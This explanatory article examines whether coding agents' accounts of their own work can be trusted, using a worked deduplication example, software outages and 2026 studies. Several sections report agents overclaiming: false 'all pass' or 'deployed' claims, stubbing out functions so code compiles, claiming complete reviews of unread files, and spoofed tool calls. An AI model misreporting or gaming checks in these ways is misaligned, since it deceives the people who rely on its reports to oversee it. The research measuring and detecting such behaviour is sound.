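# Can an AI system's explanation of its own output be trusted?

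## What it means for an AI system to explain something it made

An AI system explains its own output when it produces a piece of work along with text describing the steps it took, how the result behaves, or why it made the result that way. A language model that writes a program usually adds a paragraph describing it, and one that fixes a bug usually explains what was wrong. Researchers call a model's account of its own answers a self-explanation, and they have argued for years over how far to trust such accounts. Much of their vocabulary comes from work on models that gave a single answer, such as a label for a sentence, and has to be adapted somewhat for a system that works for half an hour, changes a dozen files and then writes a summary.

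### Agents, artefacts and traces

*The End of Code Review* (2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request for an action, such as reading a file, editing it or running the tests, and receives the result as text. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or meets a stopping condition. Agents plan and act, unlike older programming aids. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, did not count a tool that only completes lines of code as an agent.

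The model only produces text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, carries out the actions and returns the results. "Agent" therefore refers to the model and the harness together, as it does in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems.

An artefact is something this loop produces and people then use. Most are programs, but a mathematical proof, a circuit design or a newly trained model also counts.

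The loop also leaves a record, which engineers call a "trace", "transcript" or "trajectory" more or less interchangeably. Anthropic's definition covers everything, including the model's own reasoning and messages. The useful part for checking an agent's account is the trace proper, meaning the tool calls and their results, because the harness records these as they happen and the model does not compose them afterwards. If a test fails, the failure message stays in the record whatever the agent writes later.

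The artefact and the trace each contain information that the other lacks. An agent may delete data or open a file full of passwords while writing a good program, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that such effects may never appear in the resulting code. The trace records only what happened during the work, so it cannot establish how the program will handle an untested input. Sometimes there is also a state of the world to inspect. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

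### Three claims in one sentence

The following case is invented. A shop keeps a list of customers in which the same person often appears twice, because people register again after moving house. The owner asks a coding agent for a function that removes the duplicates. The agent looks at the format of the list, writes the function, and ends with this message: "I ran the tests and all pass; it keeps the newest record; I used a hash table for speed." (A hash table stores entries so that a program can go straight to one by its key, here the customer's email address, without searching the whole list.)

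The sentence runs on in one tone, but it contains claims of three kinds, and each needs a different check.

| Words in the message | Kind of claim | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests and all pass" | Work report: what the agent did | The trace |
| "it keeps the newest record" | Functional explanation: what the artefact does, how it works or why it fails | The running code |
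| "for speed" | Stated reason: why the agent made it so | The process inside the model |

The work report is the easiest to verify. The trace shows whether the agent ran the tests and, if it did, which ones passed or failed. It also shows whether the agent edited the function after the last test run, in which case "all pass" applies only to an earlier version. The owner can check all of this without understanding the code.

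The agent's explanation, "It keeps the newest record", is a claim about the function, and its truth doesn't depend on whether an AI or a person wrote the function. To check it, the owner runs the function on a list with a 2019 record followed by a 2025 record for the same email address. The 2025 record survives. The owner then swaps the two records and runs the function again. If the explanation were right, the swap would make no difference, but this time the 2019 record survives. The function therefore keeps whichever record comes last, and it seemed to keep the newest only because the shop's file is in date order. Swapping the records is an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a system to see whether the behaviour changes as an explanation predicts.

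The last clause is awkward because it holds two claims. That the function uses a hash table is a functional explanation, and reading the code settles it. "For speed" is about why the model produced this design and not another. Speed would certainly be a good reason. Comparing every record with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which for a list of 100,000 customers is almost five billion, while a hash table needs about 100,000 lookups. But the arithmetic only establishes that hash tables are fast. Perhaps the model produced one because most published solutions to this problem use one, or because a neighbouring file in the shop's code did, and speed played no part. The fact that would decide the matter is a computation inside the model, which neither the code nor the trace contains. (Whether the model has any access to it either is a separate and disputed question.)

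People can easily mistake an explanation of what something does for the reason it was chosen. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, complains that assistants often explain what their code does but not why that solution fits the project, which alternatives they considered or what trade-offs they made. A developer who wants to know why the agent chose a hash table, and gets a clear paragraph on how the hash table works, may think the question has been answered.

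The same division applies to artefacts other than programs, such as proofs. "I checked the first thousand cases by computer" is a work report, and the trace shows whether it is true. "The second lemma covers the odd numbers" is a functional explanation, which a mathematician or a proof-checking program can test on the proof itself. "I used induction because it was the shortest route" is a stated reason.

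### Plausible, faithful and correct

The standard terms for judging an explanation, plausibility and faithfulness, come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, they objected that researchers kept conflating the two. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the reasoning that actually led to the model's output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states explicitly that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

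"Faithful" has two meanings when applied to an agent's account. A stated reason is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and a work report is faithful if it matches the trace of the agent's actions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, set a strict standard for reports, under which a claim is unfaithful if it contradicts the records or goes beyond what they establish. By that standard, "all pass" is unfaithful when the agent ran only half the tests, even if the other half would have passed too.

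A functional explanation can simply be called correct if the artefact behaves as the explanation describes. A correct explanation can still describe a bad artefact. For example, "It keeps whichever record comes last" would have been a correct explanation of a function that the shop should not use.

An explanation can have one of these qualities without another. Suppose the agent had written a better version of the shop's function, one that does compare dates, and had copied the hash table from the neighbouring file. Every statement about the code would then be true, but the stated reason for the hash table, "for speed", would be false. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that guards against confusing a sound argument for an answer with a model's actual reason for giving it. The argument exists independently of any model, and a model can reach the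 same answer another way. The case for hash tables is standard textbook material, so finding it in the agent's message is weak evidence about what went on in the model.

Suppose instead that the agent that wrote the flawed version did run the tests and they all passed, but every test used a list in date order. The work report is then faithful even though the function is broken. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, a later failure on cases the builder never saw does not by itself count against what the builder's final report said about its own testing. Yang and colleagues note that good work can also come with an inaccurate account. An example would be a flawless function whose author claims to have run tests it never ran.

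*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong result. Suppose the agent had written "I keep the last record because I took the file to be in date order", and that assumption had really driven the design. The function would still have been wrong, but the explanation would have helped the owner find the error.

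None of these terms covers omissions. Suppose some customer records have no date, the function crashed on them, and the agent made it skip them without mentioning this in its message. Every claim in the message could still be true. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of omission and distinguishes whether an agent can answer a question about its work from whether its routine report gives anyone a reason to ask.

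Plausibility is the quality that readers can judge directly, and it varies with the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a layperson may accept a medical explanation in which a doctor recognises an error. Similarly, a shop owner may be satisfied to hear that a function returns "the newest record", while a programmer would ask which date field it reads. Such expertise helps with functional explanations but not much with stated reasons because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. In their view, asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility.

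An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words its answer supposedly depended on. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People would do better with these highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the answer, but the highlights would never reflect how the model decided.

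The two authors also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a model's reasoning, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. That approach seems right for the reasons an agent gives for its choices, but whether the agent ran the tests is much closer to a yes-or-no matter.

### Why people rely on the agent's account

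This matters mainly because people increasingly neither watch agents work nor read everything they produce. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using agents. A smaller follow-up in April 2026 put the figure at 59%. The longest stretches of unattended work have also grown. In usage data for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reported by The Decoder, the length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, which is short enough for a person to watch.

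Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely followed an agent in real time. They relied on the plan they had agreed with it, on test results, and on quick looks at the changes and the agent's summary of them. One developer said, "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" Twelve of the 17 worked at one company, and they mostly delegated small tasks, which made watching less necessary. Reading the code afterwards was hard because there was a lot of it and they had not written it.

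Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes do not always check its actions as closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These developers may have little evidence of what the agent did while producing the code besides its own account.

AI agents, as well as people, read these explanations. Yang and colleagues describe long tasks that run over several sessions, where an agent starting afresh depends on notes left by an earlier one. They found false claims in a good share of the reports they sampled, and the next agent can take such a claim as true and build on it.

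### The order of checks after a failure

Suppose some months later the shop's letters start going to old addresses. The owner has the function, the trace and the agent's message, and can ask the agent more questions. It makes sense to start with the checks that give a definite answer with little effort.

1. Reproduce the failure. The owner picks one customer whose new address has vanished and runs the function on that customer's original records alone. If the old address survives, the fault lies in the function and not in the program that prints the letters, and there is now a small case on which to try out any explanation.

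2. Compare the work report with the trace. Did the agent run the tests after its last edit, and did they pass? Did any test contain records out of date order? If none did, the report may have been perfectly faithful, and the shop needs a better test as well as a better function.

3. Test the functional explanation on the code. This applies to the original message and equally to any diagnosis that the agent offers once it learns of the failure, because a diagnosis is a functional explanation too. If the agent now blames missing dates, the owner can fill in the dates and see whether the right record survives.

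4. Leave the stated reason until last. Nothing in the owner's hands can settle it, and the repair seldom depends on it, since a function that compares dates will work whatever led the model to write it. The reason matters more when the owner has to decide whether to give the same agent the next job. If the agent took the file to be in date order, it may well do the same with the list of suppliers.

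## Why a failure has to be traced inside the artefact

When a program fails, the easiest response is to ask the agent to fix it and accept any change that makes the tests pass. This is sometimes good enough, but it is risky because many different programs can pass the same tests, and a visible failure is often some distance from its cause in the code.

### From a passed test to a returning fault

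Suppose the agent rewrites the shop's function so that it does compare dates. The shop writes dates as year and month with no leading zero, so March 2025 is 2025-3. One possible version converts each date into a count of months and compares the counts. Another compares the dates as text, the way a dictionary orders words. The owner tests two pairs of records, and both versions pass.

| Dates of the two records | Kept when comparing months | Kept when comparing text |
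|---|---|---|
| 2019-5 and 2025-3 (tested) | 2025-3 | 2025-3 |
| 2024-2 and 2024-7 (tested) | 2024-7 | 2024-7 |
| 2025-3 and 2025-11 (untested) | 2025-11 | 2025-3 |

On the last pair, the text version compares "3" with "1", ranks the 3 higher, and discards the November address. It makes this mistake only when a customer registers twice in one year, once between February and September and again in October or later, so the shop could use it for months without trouble.

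Two tests could not identify the rule. Ten years contain 120 months, which form 7,140 pairs of different months, so there are 2^7140 possible rules for keeping one date from each pair. Each test halves the number of rules that remain, so two tests leave 2^7138. Nearly all of these are too absurd for anyone to write, but a programmer or a model might well write a few of the wrong ones, such as comparing dates as text.

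Large companies run into the same problem. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services, Microsoft 365, suffered a worldwide outage. Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained it, traced part of the cause to a defect introduced by a July fix. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), the defect made processes on a server compete for a shared lock, and the competition was worse on machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores. The faulty software passed those tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months without visible harm.

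A failure also shows only where the damage surfaced. Letters sent to old addresses could equally come from the text comparison, a printing program that reads last month's copy of the list, or a date field that holds the customer's last purchase. At Microsoft, an early sign was that servers failed their automatic health checks, but those failures alone could not have revealed all the factors reported later. Hindustan Times reported that engineers had restarted servers and returned them to earlier settings, and that a company status account had declared the impact "now fully resolved" hours too soon. According to Lamanna's later account, the July defect had coincided with a shift of traffic from Teams onto the affected servers about 15 hours earlier and the absence of nearly 14% of their capacity. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) adds that the system for redirecting traffic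 away from unresponsive servers, which normally limits a failure, made this one worse.

A repair aimed at the symptom can leave the cause in place. Suppose the owner complains about one customer's November address, and the agent adds a rule that November beats every other month. That customer's letters now arrive. An October address still loses to a March one, and a December address now loses to a November one, which it did not do before. If the agent also used the text comparison in the list of suppliers, the fault is waiting there too. Someone who knows that the function compares text can correct every case at once and search the rest of the shop's code for the same mistake. (Reaching such a diagnosis, and testing one that an agent offers, is a subject of its own.)

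### Regenerating the artefact instead

An obvious objection is that code has become cheap. Why look for the fault when an agent can write the whole thing again?

The July 2026 account of the Bun port is the most detailed evidence that this can work. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and it was 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists crashes and memory leaks that had troubled it. Many arose because Zig programmers must write the instruction to release memory at each place that uses it, and sooner or later somebody forgets one or releases the same memory twice. Sumner's team could have kept fixing these bugs one at a time indefinitely. Rust, another language, can release memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

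So in May 2026 Sumner had copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, translate the whole program, with up to about 64 running at a time. Eleven days after starting, he merged a change that added over a million lines. He had chosen a language other than Zig because he thought a fresh Zig version would probably have the same kinds of bug.

The port was feasible because Bun already had a test suite that did not depend on Zig. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against either version, and on one Linux system they made about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner therefore didn't have to write a new description of what Bun should do, and he could merge the new code without understanding every line or believing any agent's summary of it. Reviewing agents could also compare each new file with its original, and because the translation kept the old architecture, people who knew the Zig version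 could find their way around the Rust one. Sumner read a lot of the two versions side by side. A project that starts from a paragraph of instructions has no existing tests or original code to check against.

Even so, 19 known faults got through. One involved an assertion, a check that programmers insert to catch errors during development. In Zig, the expression inside the assertion runs in every build. The Rust equivalent is removed from the build that users receive, and a call that registered files for automatic reloading was removed with it, so release builds broke while development builds worked. The two programs differed despite the shared checks, and somebody had to find out why. The port also carried over an old error from the Zig code, which became reachable when an agent left a placeholder value in the new version.

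Sumner preferred to fix the process that produced bad code and have the agents redo the code. Fixing the process also required diagnosis. For example, when he asked for everything to compile, agents got rid of the error messages by replacing the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which didn't do what the functions were supposed to do.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to validate a million new lines. The question is fair, since the tests plainly did not catch everything. They could show only that the new version did as well as the old one on whatever they covered, but that is roughly what a port needs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he isn't a disinterested judge of the result. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found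 independent evidence that the Rust version was in real use: the copy of Claude Code on his computer contained the names of 563 Rust source files.

The shop is in a harder position. "Keep the newest record" does not specify which date to use or what to do when there is none, and a newly generated function may fill those gaps differently or repeat the old mistake. Without a test on two suitable months of the same year, the owner could not tell a good replacement from a bad one. Worse, the old function has been deleting addresses from the list, and even a perfect replacement cannot recover them. To work out which customers to contact, the owner needs to know how the old function selected addresses to delete, which requires finding the fault.

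Regeneration suits artefacts with a full specification and good tests that leave nothing behind in stored data. A function that converts temperatures would qualify.

### Human-written systems that nobody fully understands

It is broadly true that nobody fully understands a large system, even one that people wrote. Microsoft's engineers, for example, were still trying one fix after another many hours into the November outage. It may therefore seem unfair to demand understanding of an AI's output, but human-written systems usually come with some help for understanding them.

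*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how engineers keep a design manageable by breaking it into parts that a person can understand separately, restricting how the parts affect one another, and repeating this at higher levels. Someone who doesn't know the whole design can then still work out which part to inspect when something fails.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) also points out that people who wrote a piece of code can compare it with what they remember writing, and why. Someone who didn't write it can only trace the code and compare it with the task description. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, Spiros Xanthos, who runs a company that sells AI tools for this kind of work, notes that experienced staff also know how a system behaves with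 real customers and other systems attached, which the code alone does not reveal.

From records, Lamanna could say which servers the July fix was for and when it went out. A good design record also lists rejected alternatives, so that a later engineer trying to simplify the code does not reintroduce a mistake the designers had avoided.

People forget and change jobs, and documents go out of date, so neither memory nor records are dependable. AI systems can also work from records. Before the Bun port began, Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide, and reviewing agents then checked the new code against it. A record written before the code can constrain it, whereas an explanation written afterwards only has to fit the code. The objection works against the view that human authorship makes a system transparent, but it gives no reason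 to do without the memory and records that make human systems repairable.

### What makes an artefact hard to read

"Opaque" covers several different problems, and what helps with one may be useless for another.

The simplest obstacle to tracing a failure is volume. The Bun change added 1,009,272 lines. Even if each line is ordinary, a person reading one line per second without a break would need about 280 hours to read them. Search tools, tests and a small failing example can narrow the part that someone has to read.

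A missing rationale can matter even for a single line of code. One of the Bun regressions came from a constant that an agent had set to 64, where the original value was 2,048. A comment beside it marked the number as a placeholder until a later phase of the work. Without the comment, an engineer would have had to guess whether somebody had chosen 64 for a reason and whether it was safe to change.

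You can ask a colleague about code they wrote. An AI agent will also answer questions about its code fluently, but a new session may have only the files and any surviving notes or trace to go on. Its answer may then be inferred from those records, as an outsider's would be, even though it sounds like the author's own account.

Unfamiliar structure is a deeper problem, because an investigator can see every part and still be misled. The classic case is the circuit that Adrian Thompson presented in 1996. He used a 10-by-10 corner of a chip on which software sets each cell's function and connections. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, without a clock or outside components to measure time. A genetic algorithm began with 50 random configurations, tried each on the real chip, and bred new ones from the better performers with small random changes. After two to three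 weeks and about 5,000 rounds, the circuit worked perfectly as far as he could see on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced the wiring and kept only the cells with a connected path to the output, which removed about half. He then fixed cells at constant values and watched for any change in performance. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary. Several of these had no connected path to the output, so he had ruled them out when he traced the wiring. Fixing one of them severely degraded the circuit, even though its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

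The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved but began to falter outside that range. When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and 100 more rounds of evolution brought it back to a perfect score. He could regenerate the circuit without understanding it because the score measured the whole task and the circuit stored nothing of value.

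A language model works differently from the process that designed the circuit, and the code it writes mostly resembles code that people have written, so the circuit is better treated as an extreme case. Still, it shows that a careful explanation based on a complete diagram can be wrong, and that an intervention can expose the error.

Tracing a failure is even harder in a trained model. Its behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights set by training, and a single weight need not correspond to anything a person could name. An agent that builds a spam filter may hand over a short, readable training program along with a file of weights that nobody can read. People commonly deal with a faulty model by regenerating it, which means training it again on better data, but someone still has to know what was wrong with the old data.

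### Whether people understand code that AI wrote for them

Software researchers have begun to use the term "comprehension debt" for the gap between what a team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to maintain it. As with a loan, a team that doesn't take the time to understand its code saves time now but must make up for it when something has to change. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who committed AI-written code without knowing why it worked and got stuck when they had to modify it. The study drew on 621 diaries by 207 students, according to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026). Professionals do this knowingly. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026) said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." Another described giving bugs back to the AI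 to analyse and fix, then rerunning the tests, which keeps the project going without anyone understanding the code better.

Diaries and interviews can't show how large the gap is. The most direct measurement comes from Oertel and colleagues, who gave 35 students, academics and developers small programming tasks in Java. Each participant wrote one solution by hand and another with a chat model's help. The researchers then planted errors in both and asked the participant to find them. They hadn't mentioned this part beforehand, so that nobody would study the code in preparation. On average, people were 20% faster with the code they had written themselves and found 11% more of the errors. Those who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. These differences are fairly modest, but each task involved a single method, and participants had produced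 the code in the same session. The effect in a large system several months later is unknown.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a new tool while AI helps them use it. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, and then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The assisted group scored 17% lower (p = 0.010) and was not significantly faster. *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (divyavanmahajan, 2026), a programmer's note on the trial, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, and says the gap was widest on the debugging questions.

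How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin found six patterns of use, and in the three that preserved learning, people kept thinking about the problem themselves. But participants chose their own patterns, so those who asked conceptual questions might have done well anyway, and with some two dozen people split among six patterns, there were very few in each. The quiz also tested general knowledge of Trio, not of the code each person had just produced, so the trial is better evidence about skills than about reading a particular artefact.

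Other results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another experiment, with 54 students, those who had built a website with a coding agent were substantially worse at saying what parts of their own code were for than those who had used a chatbot. The second experiment is closer to the situation of someone with an agent's finished output, though students may not be typical of professionals.

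The evidence does not show that using more AI necessarily means understanding less. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* argues that a person can delegate a lot and keep the debt low by testing and explaining what comes back, while one opaque component in a critical place can create a lot of debt. In practice, it is hard to know which situation one is in. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, observes that programmers who don't understand a system normally find out when they fail to change it. Someone who approves an agent's change after the automatic tests have passed gets no such warning.

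### The outages at Amazon and Microsoft

Some commentators think that comprehension debt has already contributed to large failures. The two best-known candidates are weak evidence for this.

While Microsoft's services were still down in November 2026, Hindustan Times asked whether companies were relying too much on AI-written code and losing the knowledge needed to repair their own systems. It noted that Microsoft had not attributed the outage to such code. Most of the experts it quoted came from technology vendors. Microsoft described the outage as "not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement of 13 November, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026). Comprehension debt could explain the delay in finding the cause, but so could a rare fault in a complicated system.

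The Amazon case is less clear. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail website had suffered four serious incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the newspaper had seen two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, and someone had deleted the reference before the meeting.

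Amazon replied in a public statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed systems that let a user's error spread further than it should have. These descriptions seem to conflict unless the company counts only the spread of the error as the cause. If Amazon's account is accurate, there was no AI-written code to debug, but an engineer had acted on an AI tool's explanation of a system without discovering that it was wrong.

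## Checking the agent's report of what it did

In 2026, several research groups did large-scale studies comparing agents' reports of their work with the records of it. They found many reports in which the agent claimed to have done more than it had, but the rates ranged from under 2% to 80%, mostly because the groups counted different things.

### One report, claim by claim

Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to correct the date comparison everywhere in the shop's code. When it finishes, the agent writes, "I went through all six files that use customer dates, replaced the text comparison and ran the tests, which all pass. The new version is live." The owner can check this report in four steps.

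1. Split the message into claims that could be true or false separately. Here there are four: the agent read six files, it replaced the comparison, all the tests passed, and the new version is running.
2. Find the record that could support each claim. The agent's own plans and notes don't count.
3. Compare the record with the claim on object, conditions and time. Does the record concern the same file, test or version? Does it cover every case that the claim covers? Did anything change afterwards?
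4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. A contradicted claim conflicts with the record. An unsupported claim may be true, but the records do not establish it.

| Type of claim | Record that settles it | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| File read | Tool results containing text from the file | Which files, and how much of each |
| Test run | The command and its complete output | Which tests ran, and whether the agent edited anything later |
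| Change made | The diff, a list of the lines added and removed | Whether the change is in the right place, and in every place |
| Deployment done | The deployment log and the version now running | Whether that version contains the change |

In the shop's case, the trace contains text from only five of the six files. A complete trace includes every tool call, so the missing file contradicts the first claim. The diff shows the new comparison in both places that needed it, which supports the second. The tests passed, but only before the agent's last edit, so "all pass" is unsupported. The last entry in the deployment log records a successful deployment of the version from before the repair, which contradicts the claim that the new version is live.

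The owner can check the unsupported claim by running the tests again. The contradicted claims mean that work is missing, and they are a reason to check the rest of the message more carefully.

Checks on an agent's report can be too strict. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that said an installation command had generated a particular file. The trace showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file. They recommend concentrating on claims that people rely on to decide what to accept, merge or deploy, and those are usually worth checking further.

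The procedure also depends on a genuine trace. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts (cited in Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). An ordinary coding session is very different from that test, but a log is still weaker evidence if the agent can write to it.

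### What goes wrong in real reports

Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a collection of sessions between developers and coding agents in public software projects. They began with claims that the agent conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories, and a few fit more than one.

Overstated task success was the largest category, with 235 claims (69.3%). In one case, an agent combined some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the project's main repository instead of a contributor's separate copy, where the user was waiting for it. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was meant to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

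In 45 claims (13.3%), agents misreported what they had observed. One agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. Another ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It reported "All clean" based on the one remaining line, which showed the number of files and that no fixes had been applied. That line can also appear when the checker has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error.

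In 28 claims (8.3%), the agent attributed real evidence to the wrong thing. One agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request (a set of changes that others review before it is merged into a project), but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. Another reported production as "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older version. The remaining category, faulty technical explanations, had 42 claims (12.4%) about why things work or fail, not what the agent did.

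Most of these agents had done real work, so a reader who looks only for invented actions would miss many errors. The agent that wrote "Done" had run its tests, and the health check was real. A reader would find the errors only by asking where the work went, which version the check covered, or what the filtered output left out.

These cases include only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users can easily see that a plugin hangs, but they are unlikely to notice that an agent never opened a file. Errors that are hard to notice may be more common than the categories suggest.

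To measure how common unfaithful reports are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and took one report from each. One author compared the claims with the records, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The published scores for their detector imply a lower rate for individual claims, with about 484 of the 2,356 claims used to test it, or roughly one in five, being unfaithful.

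Sorting out a challenged claim took another 4.3 messages from the user on average. The agent's recorded responses and tool runs took another 12.7 minutes on average, although the median was 5.6 minutes. This doesn't include the time developers spent reading or thinking, so it is a poor measure of the burden on them. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a comparison sample, but some of them were presumably annoyed that the software still didn't work. The harm from false claims that nobody challenged is unknown.

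### Using a model as the checker

Checking every claim by hand is tedious, so Yang and colleagues built a tool called FaithDetector to automate the work. It uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and follows much the same procedure as the shop's owner. It receives the report and the trace up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and compares each with the records. The four categories guide what it looks for. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence. It isn't given the later conversation, in which a user might have pointed out an error.

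For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same reports and traces and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. FaithDetector missed about 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 42 faithful ones. Unlike the simple request, it caught the claim that a list had "infinite scroll" when the code used a "Load more" button.

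This is a good result, but the test used the researchers' own annotations, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector. The two methods also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show whether the categories caused the difference in results. Nobody has tested whether people make better decisions with the detector's output. For someone without the tool, the 60% figure may be more useful. A model given a general request to find false claims missed two in five, even with the trace available, so it is probably better to have the checking model list the claims and cite a record for each.

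### Reviews with unread files

Users seldom notice when an agent has skipped part of what it was asked to read. Smyth and colleagues designed a benchmark, OverclaimBench, to measure this kind of skipping. Each of its five tasks asks an agent to review a collection of files. Two use ordinary text: planning work from a software team's backlog, and vetting a set of mathematical proofs. The others are a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. Every tested model can take in all of a task's files at once. The instructions also ask the agent to report how it scoped its review.

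The researchers ran each of twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were commercial models running in their developers' own command-line tools, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, running in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs.

A program first determined which files the agent had "touched", using a lenient standard. A file counted if any tool result contained at least one line found in no other file in the collection. Results returned to subagents, the additional agents that some systems start to do part of the work, also counted. Then Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, read the agent's final reply, its saved report and the list of untouched files, and classified what the agent had told the user.

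The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each task and recorded which lines an agent would need to read to find them.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files out and disclosed it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

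Of all runs, 774 (67.9%) were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. By that standard, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. Only the explicit claims are strictly overclaims, and they made up 52.8%. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects 58.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The unread files probably explain the difference. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed even more defects, but their users at least knew the review was incomplete. The comparison also pools tasks of unequal difficulty, since disclosures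 were more common in the proof review, where defects were generally harder to find.

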